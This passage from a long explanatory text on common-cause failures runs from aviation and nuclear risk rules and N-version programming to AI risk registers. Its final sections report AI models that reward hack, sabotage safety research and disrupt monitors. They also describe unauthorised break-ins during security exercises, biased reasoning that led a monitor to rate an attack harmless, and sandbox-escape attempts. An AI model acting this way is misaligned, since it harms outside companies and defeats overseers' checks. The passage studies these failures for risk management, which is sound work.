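- Adding further protection, such as a monitor that would reveal the fault, is impractical.
- If any one latent fault is already present, the combined rate of all the failures that could then cause the catastrophe is "remote", which in numbers means no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
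- For each of those failures, the latent faults that could combine with it have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

These limits apply on top of the usual 10⁻⁹. The table shows why the FAA wanted them. All four designs have the same average rate, but only two would meet the new limits.

| Chance that the latent fault is present | Rate of the second failure, per hour | Average rate of catastrophe, per hour | Result |
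|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | fails, latent fault too likely |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | within both limits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | within both limits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | fails, second failure too likely |

The first design is plausible. If a valve jams once in a million hours and nobody ever checks it, it has about a 5% chance of jamming during a 50,000-hour life. Checking it every 1,000 hours would keep the chance of an undetected jam to 1 in 1,000. The FAA would rather have the aircraft test itself, or the pilots test the part, than rely on mechanics to inspect it at long intervals.

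Boeing suggested applying the limit of 1 in 1,000 to "the latent failure". The FAA instead followed EASA and applied it to the sum of the latent failures' probabilities, so a manufacturer can't meet the limit by dividing one latent failure into five smaller ones.

The rule applies when a manufacturer seeks approval for a new type of aircraft, so it does little for the thousands already flying. It also wouldn't have covered the combination in Madrid, because one of the two things that went wrong was a mistake by the crew.

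Deferred repairs and hidden faults can also combine. An aircraft may be three failures away from a catastrophe when everything works, two when an item on the list is broken, and only one if there is a hidden fault as well. EASA asks manufacturers to avoid list entries that allow this where practical, for example by requiring a check for the hidden fault before each flight. For systems that affect the aircraft's structural strength, the FAA's rule now requires the master list to take into account both the known fault and any later ones.

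### Recalculating the risk at a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants also run with equipment out of service, because they do much of their maintenance while the reactor is operating. 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4), part of the NRC's maintenance rule, requires the owner to "assess and manage" the increase in risk before starting the work. The assessment covers the combination of equipment that will be out of service. Many plants use a *risk monitor*, a version of the plant's risk assessment that staff update as equipment is taken out of service and returned.

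The industry's guideline for complying with the rule, NUMARC 93-01, judges a combination mainly by how much it adds to the chance of core damage while it lasts, calculated as the increase in core damage frequency multiplied by the duration. Below 1 in a million, the plant's normal work controls are enough. Between 1 and 10 in a million, managers should limit the risk, for example by shortening the job or protecting the remaining equipment. Above 10 in a million, the plant should not normally enter the combination by choice. The guideline also calls for careful thought before the core damage frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000 per year, however short the job.

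The miniature plant from the section on nuclear goals shows how this works. It has two diesel generators and a steam-driven pump to protect the core if grid power fails. The table assumes that each job takes a week.

| Out of service | Core damage frequency during the week, per million years | Added chance of core damage | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | none | |
| Steam-driven pump | 88 | 0.9 in a million | normal controls |
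| One diesel | 230 | 3.6 in a million | limit the risk |
| Pump and one diesel | 1,038 | 19 in a million | avoid |

If the plant does the two jobs in separate weeks, they add a total of about 4.6 in a million to the risk. Doing them in the same week adds four times as much, so the owner can avoid most of the added risk by changing the schedule, without buying equipment.

Some plants use these calculations to set their repair deadlines as well. Operating licences traditionally give each item a fixed time limit, much as a minimum equipment list does. In 2007 the NRC allowed the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, to calculate many of these limits from the equipment out of service, up to 30 days. The plant therefore has more time for a repair when everything else is working than when other equipment is also out of service.

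The thresholds apply to one period of work at a time, so small additions can still accumulate. Twenty separate weeks without the steam-driven pump would each fall below the lowest threshold but together add 18 in a million to the year's risk, almost half of the plant's normal yearly risk.

### Forbidding, recalculating or using judgement

Banning certain pairs of faults is the easiest of these methods to apply. A mechanic on a night shift can check for them in a minute, and an inspector can check again afterwards. The ban works only for pairs that somebody thought of in advance, and it can miss an unacceptable group of three faults in which every pair is acceptable.

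Recalculation can handle any combination of equipment in the model. In the miniature plant, it would cover the pump and the diesel together even if no procedure mentioned that combination. But the result depends on the model and on what staff enter. A risk monitor that assumes an average chance of losing grid power will underestimate the risk on the day of a storm unless someone adjusts it. It will also treat equipment with a latent fault as working.

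Pilots and dispatchers know things that neither a list nor a model contains, such as the weather at the destination, how tired the crew is, and whether a fault seems odd. But they usually have little time and a full aircraft waiting, and they may not know how the systems are connected. A pilot cannot practically work out that two faults together raise the risk a hundredfold when each alone looks minor. Recognising the danger in Madrid required knowing that a temperature probe and a takeoff warning shared a relay.

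Airlines have some good reasons not to copy the nuclear method in full. A plant can plan maintenance weeks ahead, while an airline may have less than an hour to decide whether to fly with a fault. An airline can also prevent a crash simply by keeping the aircraft on the ground, whereas a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

Airlines could probably use more calculation than the rules require. EASA already tells manufacturers to use fault trees to identify which listed items contribute to hazardous and catastrophic conditions. A manufacturer could use the same trees to check pairs and groups of three of these items by computer, then give airlines a tool that flags the dangerous combinations when a mechanic defers a repair. The crew would still have to judge the weather, their workload and anything unusual, but they would no longer have to work out the connections between systems.

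## Common causes and the failure of independence assumptions

Two devices that share a fuse, a relay or a fuel tank can fail together. A *common cause* is a single fault, condition or mistaken assumption that makes several hazards or safeguards go wrong at once. The relay that may have silenced the takeoff warning in Madrid would be one example, and the bad fuel that stops both diesels in the miniature nuclear plant is another.

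The effect of a common cause on risk depends on what it connects. If it connects separate hazards, accidents come in clusters but their average number stays the same. If it connects the safeguards against one hazard, the accident can be a hundred times as likely as estimated. And if many estimates depend on one assumption, a mistake in it can make every one of them too low.

### Fifty hazards and one power supply

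Suppose a hazard log has fifty entries, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident in a year. The expected number of accidents is 0.05 a year whether or not the hazards are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 4.9%, and it will usually be the only one that year. If all fifty accidents instead happen whenever one power supply fails, and at no other time, the chance of any accident falls to 0.1%, but the site would then have fifty at once.

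A manager who looked only at the chance of an accident would think the shared power supply made the site almost fifty times safer. The site would probably have a better record too, with a 90% chance of no accidents in a century, compared with about five expected accidents at a site with independent hazards.

In practice, clustering is likely to raise the expected number of deaths, even though the expected number of accidents is the same. One ambulance crew can treat one casualty promptly but not fifty, so some people will die of injuries they would have survived if the accidents had been spread out.

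### How a shared cause defeats backups

Suppose a single hazard has two safety channels, either of which can shut a machine down, and each fails to act 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying the two figures gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail, but this is valid only if one channel's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

The *beta-factor model*, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, corrects the figure by dividing each channel's failures into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that disable every channel in the group, and the rest strike each channel separately. If each channel fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is about

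βp + (1 − β)²p²

If only a tenth of failures are shared, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the figure for independent channels. The table compares some ways to improve the system.

| Design | All channels fail, if independent | All channels fail, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, each failing 1 time in 1,000, β = 10% | 1 in a million | 101 in a million |
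| Add a third channel | 0.001 in a million | 100 in a million |
| Make each of the two channels ten times more reliable | 0.01 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Keep the two original channels but cut β to 1% | 1 in a million | 11 in a million |

In the beta-factor model, adding a third channel barely reduces the risk, because the shared causes disable it too. An engineer who assumed independence would expect a thousandfold reduction. Cutting the shared fraction reduces the risk about as much as making both channels ten times more reliable, and it may cost far less if it only requires moving a cable.

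The model probably overestimates the risk of large groups of components failing together. A batch of bad bearings might stop two of a plant's four pumps, but the model allows only for failures of one pump or of all four. Nuclear analysts often use more detailed models, with separate fractions for failures that strike two, three or more components. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) explains that these models can give the same results for every pair of components but different results for larger groups. The simple version is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in industry.

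### Where beta values come from

The best source for estimating β is a record of real failures. If plants report 100 pump failures, and 10 of them came from events that also stopped the pump's twin, β is 10%. But shared failures are rare, so analysts usually have to pool records from many plants, whose layout and maintenance may differ from those of the plant being studied.

IEC 61508 offers another method for systems without such records. Engineers answer questions about the design, such as whether the channels are in separate cabinets and whether different people maintain them, and convert the score into a value of β. Sensible precautions lower β, but the score is a judgement about the design and doesn't measure how often its channels fail together. Other analysts choose a cautious generic value, as Cooper and Kuritzky did for the site with two reactors.

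The calculated risk is nearly proportional to β, so an analyst who picks 5% instead of 10% roughly halves it without changing the system. Reporting the result for both values would at least show how much it depends on the choice of β.

A fault in one component is evidence about the others. In the example with two channels, the second normally fails 1 time in 1,000, but if the first has just failed for an unknown reason, the second fails about 1 time in 10. NRC analysts assessing a deficiency in one component therefore also adjust the probability that its backups share the problem. In their experience, this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the deficiency's importance.

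### One wrong assumption behind fifty estimates

The fifty hazards in the log could be physically separate and still depend on one assumption. Perhaps every estimate assumes that operators will respond to an alarm within ten minutes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that this is wrong, and that each hazard would then have a 20% chance of causing an accident instead of 0.1%. The expected number of accidents becomes

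0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.249

or about 0.25, five times the total in the log. The table compares this with the earlier cases.

| Fifty hazards | Expected accidents | Chance of at least one | Average number when any happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05 | 4.9% | 1 |
| All caused by one power failure | 0.05 | 0.1% | 50 |
| Independent, with a 2% chance that a shared assumption is wrong | 0.25 | 6.8% | 3.7 |

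Adding up the entries still works if each estimate includes the chance that the assumption is wrong, which would raise each one from 1 in 1,000 to about 5 in 1,000. But analysts normally estimate each hazard as if the assumption were true. Someone checking a single entry might reasonably think a 2% doubt about the assumption is too small to mention, and fifty people checking one entry each could all make the same decision.

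Four-fifths of the expected accidents in this example come from the possibility that the operators are too slow. Testing their response time could therefore improve safety more than a great deal of work on individual hazards. Nobody is likely to know that the chance of error is exactly 2%, but even a 0.5% chance would double the total in the log.

Nuclear analysts look for such assumptions. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, give the example of a plant running on batteries, where analysts may have no data on how quickly operators can switch off equipment to save power. The guidance tells analysts to list such assumptions, change those that could matter, and see whether the plant's total risk would then exceed the NRC's guidelines. This shows how much the result depends on each assumption,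 but someone still has to judge how likely the assumption is to be wrong.

### Two valves and one uncertain failure rate

Estimates can also be linked because they come from the same data. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described this problem in 1981, and nuclear engineers call it the *state-of-knowledge correlation*.

In an invented example, a plant has two valves of a new model, and cooling fails only if both stick. Engineers think there is a 90% chance that valves of this model stick 1 time in 1,000, and a 10% chance that they stick 11 times in 1,000. The average for one valve is 2 in 1,000, and squaring that gives an estimate of 4 in a million for the chance that both stick.

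But both valves are the same model, so if one has the higher failure rate, the other has it too. The engineers should square each possible rate first and then take the average:

0.9 × (0.001)² + 0.1 × (0.011)² = 0.000013

The correct figure is 13 in a million, more than three times as high. Nothing physical connects the valves in this example. The engineers need the correction only because they don't yet know the true rate, and once they do, they can multiply as usual.

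In general, the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, a measure of how spread out the possible values are. So the less the engineers know about the valves, the more they underestimate the risk by multiplying averages. The error grows with longer chains of backups, and with three such valves it would be nearly seventeenfold.

Drouin and colleagues repeat the calculation with Apostolakis and Kaplan's data for two motor-operated valves. The average failure probability of one valve was 1.5 in 1,000. Treating the estimates as independent gave a probability of 2.3 in a million that both would fail, while the correct figure was 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. Assuming independence also made the result look far more certain than it was, because it gave a variance about fifty times too small.

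To avoid this error, analysts group components whose failure rates come from the same data. A computer then calculates the plant's risk thousands of times. On each run, it draws a new failure rate for each group and uses it for every component in that group, so if the rate is high for one valve, it is high for all of them. The average over all the runs is the plant's estimated risk.

A common-cause group in the beta-factor model might contain the pumps in one cooling system, because one maintenance error could stop them all. But a data group might contain every pump of that type in the plant, including pumps in different buildings that no single event is likely to disable. Drouin and colleagues warn that correcting for one kind of link doesn't correct for the other, so the plant's risk model should include both corrections.

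Ignoring the correlation can also remove accidents from the total. A plant has so many possible combinations of failures that analysts discard those with an estimated frequency below a cut-off, such as one in a billion per year. An estimate that ignores the correlation may put a combination just below the cut-off when it belongs above it. This could matter more for future reactors, because designers expect their total risk to be lower, so each missing combination would be a larger share of it.

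Data from the plant's own valves, collected separately for each type, would reduce the correction. Averages of linked estimates can still be added safely, so the problem affects backups much more than the sum of separate hazards. But analysts will understate the uncertainty in that sum if they assume that errors in the individual estimates cancel out.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical copies of a program make poor backups, because they all make the same mistake on the same input. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed *N-version programming* as a solution. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

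John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that condition in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

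They then ran every version on the same million random inputs, compared its 241 outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program, and counted a failure if any output differed. The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed more than 1 time in 1,000.

If the versions had failed independently, two or more should have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed at once. That count is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

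Many of the shared mistakes involved geometry. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at the second point is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. All the common faults they had examined turned up at both universities.

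### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped invent the method, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom process with too little acceptance testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

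Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different mistakes in different parts of two programs can produce wrong answers on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined how this happened in the 27 versions in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

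More testing might not have helped as much as the critics expected, because people who write tests can overlook the same difficult cases as people who write programs. The strongest reply to the critics was a further experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A NASA team that included one of the critics tested twenty programs from four universities, written with a method similar to UCLA's, and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

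The critics were right that a small student program is limited evidence about large professional systems, and Knight and Leveson had said that their result might not apply to other programs. But the UCLA experiments had also used students. Knight and Leveson clearly had the better case on the narrower question of whether engineers may assume independence without testing it.

Their data also show that majority voting helped a lot, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The average version failed 700 times in a million, while the average group of three, with voting, failed about 40 times in a million. Based on the failure rates of the individual versions, independence would have given about 1 failure in a million.

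*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Two or more of the 48 accepted versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times, so voting mostly removed mistakes that one version made alone. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used different programming problems and found that voting among three AI-written programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have allowed.

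### Looking for what the safeguards share

A fault tree is a good place to start looking for common causes. Wherever an accident needs two failures at once, the analyst has multiplied two probabilities and so assumed that the failures are independent. The team can look at each of these points and ask what could cause both failures. The table lists such causes for the fan and the oxygen alarm in the nitrogen vault.

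| What they might share | How both could fail | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One blown fuse stops the fan and the alarm | Give the alarm its own battery |
| Location | A fire in the vault destroys both | Put the fan's motor outside |
| Maintenance | A technician switches both off for a service and forgets to switch them on | Service them on different days and have someone else check |
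| Software | One controller runs both and freezes | Wire the alarm directly to its sensor |
| Specification | The designers of both assumed too small a leak | Have a second team estimate the leak |

Drawings show some of these links, but others are visible only on site. Two cables that are separate on a wiring diagram may run through the same hole in a wall. Aircraft engineers therefore also inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could be damaged together, and work out everything that a single event, such as a burst tyre, might hit. Maintenance records can show that the same person calibrated every sensor on the same afternoon.

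The search for common causes has to extend across systems. For example, the FAA exempts some single brake failures from its general system safety rule because a separate rule limits how much they may lengthen the stopping distance. But if a broken hydraulic line in the brakes also affects the spoilers, the wing panels that help slow an aircraft after landing, the manufacturer has to assess that failure under the general rule as well.

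Engineers can add a shared cause they have identified directly to the fault tree, as the analysts did with the miniature plant's fuel tank. They use β for the causes they haven't identified, so a team that has already added the fuel tank to the tree should exclude fuel problems from β to avoid counting them twice. To apply β, the NRC groups components that are likely to fail from the same causes, usually because they have a similar job, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

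The hazard log needs a similar check for links between the safeguards against different hazards. If it had a column listing what each entry relies on, including power supplies, crews and assumptions, the team could find all the entries that depend on the same thing and recalculate them together as if that thing had failed.

### What diversity can and can't provide

Once engineers know what the safeguards share, they can make them different, and the most useful differences are usually in how the safeguards work. The miniature plant's steam-driven pump doesn't need diesel fuel, so bad fuel can't stop it, whereas a third diesel from another manufacturer could still draw from the same tank. But a strong enough earthquake could destroy both the pump and the diesels.

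Diversity also has drawbacks. Two kinds of pump need two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training, which gives technicians more opportunities to make mistakes. Two teams of programmers cost about twice as much as one, and both may misread the same sentence in the specification. The extra money might do more good if one team spent it on better testing, but Knight and Leveson complained that hardly anyone had compared the alternatives.

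Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers also can't confirm independence by testing when they need extreme reliability. If two programs were as reliable as the airliner's two control channels and failed independently, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Observing one such failure would take more than a million years of testing on a single pair of computers. Much shorter tests could reveal a strong link between the programs' failures, but they couldn't rule out a weak one that would still push the joint failure rate above the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition.

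It is therefore safer to assign diverse backups a lower β than identical ones, but not a β of zero. Designers can also make the system depend less on the majority being right. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures to land. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Either system could respond safely to a mistake in one program without identifying which program was wrong, but neither could detect a mistake that gave both programs the same wrong answer.

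## Shared causes behind separate AI hazards

An AI company's risk register might list cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation, and loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. The company could give each risk its own tests, team and limit. But all four risks come from the same model, so a change that makes it more capable or less trustworthy can raise several of them at once.

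The table traces these entries back to their causes. It is a simplified example, not a real company's register.

| Entry | Abilities the harm depends on | Dispositions that raise the risk | Causes specific to the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Writing code, working through long tasks | Ignoring limits in order to finish a task | Access to networks and hacking tools |
| Biological weapons | Scientific reasoning, explaining procedures | Going along with harmful requests | Knowledge of dangerous biology, laboratory materials |
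| Loss of control | Planning, writing code, working through long tasks | Deceiving people, evading oversight | Permissions the company gives the model |
| Manipulation | Writing well, predicting how people will react | Dishonesty | Number of users and how much they trust the model |

A program that only reads X-rays has few hazards linked by a shared cause, because it can't write malware or plan a long task. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and deal with narrow systems like this one.

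Shared causes can also undermine the arguments that a model is safe. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggested that developers break the claim that a system won't cause a catastrophe into specific outcomes and argue that each is unlikely. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause an outcome, or that it is able to but reliably behaves well. If the developer relies on inability for three outcomes, a more capable successor may invalidate all three arguments. A single flaw in training could do the same to arguments that rely on good behaviour.

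### One number behind many test scores

Researchers can test whether abilities rise together by comparing many models' scores on many *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They can use *factor analysis*, or the closely related principal component analysis, to find a single number per model that reproduces as much of the variation in the scores as possible. The remaining variation comes from noise or more specific skills.

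In the simplest case, there are *k* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, which is zero or more. The share of the variance that one component can explain is then

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, the component explains 85% of the variance. With no correlation it explains 25%, because it can always match one of the four benchmarks. The share of variance explained therefore means little unless it is compared with the share expected by chance.

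Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a related method on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They predicted each score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On average, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and for 81% on those with more than 40.

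Outside the 38 benchmarks, the capability number also closely tracked the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length. This matters for loss of control because a model that can finish long tasks can do more without anyone checking its work. Some earlier measures of general capability, including one from 2024, assumed that capability depended on computing power or task length, but Ho and colleagues assumed neither.

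Their data include both old and new models, and the new ones are better at almost everything, which strengthens the correlations. Specialisation would probably explain more of the differences among models released in the same month. But a risk register must cover the change from one model to its successor, so the general trend is the right thing to examine.

More seriously, the benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so they provide only indirect evidence about manipulation. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues note that dividing one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, much as splitting a hazard lengthens a hazard log.

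### Four safety margins and one update

In these data, the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, which is close to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Suppose a company's current model has a capability of 2.5 and the next one will be 0.55 units higher, at 3.05. The company requires extra safeguards for an entry once a model scores 50% on that entry's test. (Apart from the 0.55, all the figures are invented, and α is 4 for every test.)

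| Entry | Difficulty of the test | Current model's score | Next model's score | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 2.7 | 31% | 80% | required |
| Cyberattack | 2.8 | 23% | 73% | required |
| Biological weapons | 2.9 | 17% | 65% | required |
| Loss of control | 3.2 | 6% | 35% | not yet |

Before the update, every team had a margin of at least 19 percentage points. Afterwards, three of the four entries were over the limit, and at the same pace the fourth would exceed it in about three months. A single increase in capability had reduced all four margins, which the company had been counting separately.

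The problems would occur together, as with the fifty hazards that shared a power supply. The company would need three sets of safeguards at once, possibly from the same few engineers.

Percentage scores also don't show how close a limit is. Because the curve is S-shaped, one update raises a score from 6% to 35%. The company could instead report the margins in units of capability, here 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Readers could then see that an update of 0.55 would exceed each of the first three.

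### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A model's dispositions affect whether it uses its abilities to cause harm. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure computer code also began to give harmful advice and behave deceptively on subjects unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. (A model is *misaligned* if it tends to act against what its developers or users intend.)

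OpenAI researchers later found a similar effect with medical advice. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. One had previously gone through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model receives a score for each attempt at a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Part of that training had rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

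| Test | Fall without the earlier training | Fall with the earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench Professional) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In the model without the earlier training, bad medical advice did about as much damage outside medicine as within it. The model with the earlier training became almost as bad on one of the medical tests but kept much more of its good behaviour elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that any kind of reinforcement learning might have had this effect, because the comparison model had none.

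Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. In another experiment, the researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with health conversations in which they rewarded good behaviour. The model then did better than a comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and scored an average of 11.3 percentage points higher across all the tests. On a test of whether models avoid cheating when a coding task is impossible, the score rose from 14% to 40%.

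These experiments show that one change in training can affect many kinds of behaviour, but not how closely those behaviours are linked in ordinary models. Jagadeesh and colleagues examined this by comparing OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. One component explained 28.2% of the variance, while chance would have given between 15.3% and 20.8%. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.107.

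Dispositions therefore seem much less uniform than capabilities, although the two studies used different methods and their percentages aren't directly comparable. Noisy tests also lower correlations, so the true link may be stronger than 28.2% suggests. Still, a company could not safely assume that a model that scores well on honesty would also respect limits on what it may do.

### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

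*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, for example by writing a program that outputs the answers a test expects without doing the calculation. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of models that had learned to do this during reinforcement learning.

The models went on to misbehave in ways that had little to do with passing tests. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post that quotes the study, lists sabotaging safety research, disrupting monitors, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. In one test, Anthropic asked a model to write a tool for detecting reward hacking. The tools it sabotaged were only 65% as effective as normal ones, according to *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a summary of the study. These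 behaviours would fall under at least two entries in the example register, cyberattack and loss of control.

How far the misbehaviour spread depended heavily on how Anthropic presented the cheating during training. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable, learning to cheat caused less misbehaviour elsewhere. This suggests that the models learned something about what conduct was normal for them, as well as a way to pass tests.

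In 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks it could cheat on. Anthropic then put this model and eight ordinary Claude models in a simulation where the only way to finish a task was to attack an outside company. The cheating model attacked the company in 38% of runs, and the ordinary models never did. But Anthropic found no evidence that the cheating model sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself, so the misbehaviour spread less widely than in the 2025 study.

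*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a framework for measuring why traits like these become more common. It separates the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less frequent. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simpler model of the same problem, compares the process to evolution, in which a trait spreads if it does better than the alternatives.

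Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts during training, divided equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn rewards in 1,000 attempts. With a hundred kinds, the trick can earn rewards in only 100 attempts, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 10,000. Training on more kinds of task makes a model more useful, but it may also strengthen this habit, which affects many of the hazards in the register.

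Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this habit *reward seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model might not cheat on a test because it expects the grader to notice. It would then pass, but might behave differently where it expected nobody to check. Several entries in a register could have good test results for this one reason, and those results would all be misleading in the same situations.

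The evidence for reward seeking is mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported that versions of o3 from later in one training run sided more with what they had learned their grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. That was a small project for a training course, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward seeker.

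### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, examines four incidents with shared causes, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security exercises. The exercises involved four models and seven runs, and four of the runs attacked the same target.

The same outside partner had built all the exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but setup mistakes had left them connected. In its first report, which covered three of the incidents, Anthropic explained that neither company knew this at the time. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. An incident log with seven entries would therefore greatly overstate the number of independent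 failures.

The faulty setup gave the models the opportunity, but they also had to keep going. Anthropic identified two recurring dispositions. Models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing (biased reasoning), and they were willing to cause harm to finish a task (recklessness).

Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran that part.

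Correcting the setup would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not have changed the dispositions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. A company that recorded only the setup as the cause could easily have missed the connection between the four incidents and this test.

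Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning, but it did find one training decision that probably contributed. Some of its training tasks are impossible to finish properly, and the model earns reward only for accepting that. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.

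The biased reasoning also weakened a safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and reran the monitor, it flagged about 50%. The disposition that led the model to attack also produced reasoning that caused the monitor to classify the attack as harmless.

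### Evidence that the hazards are partly separate

Anthropic then tested eight of its models in two kinds of simulation. In one, a model could finish a security exercise only by going beyond its permitted targets. In the other, it could finish ordinary software tasks only by probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which it runs. If a single general disposition to ignore limits explained both results, the models that behaved worst in one simulation should also have behaved worst in the other.

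| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

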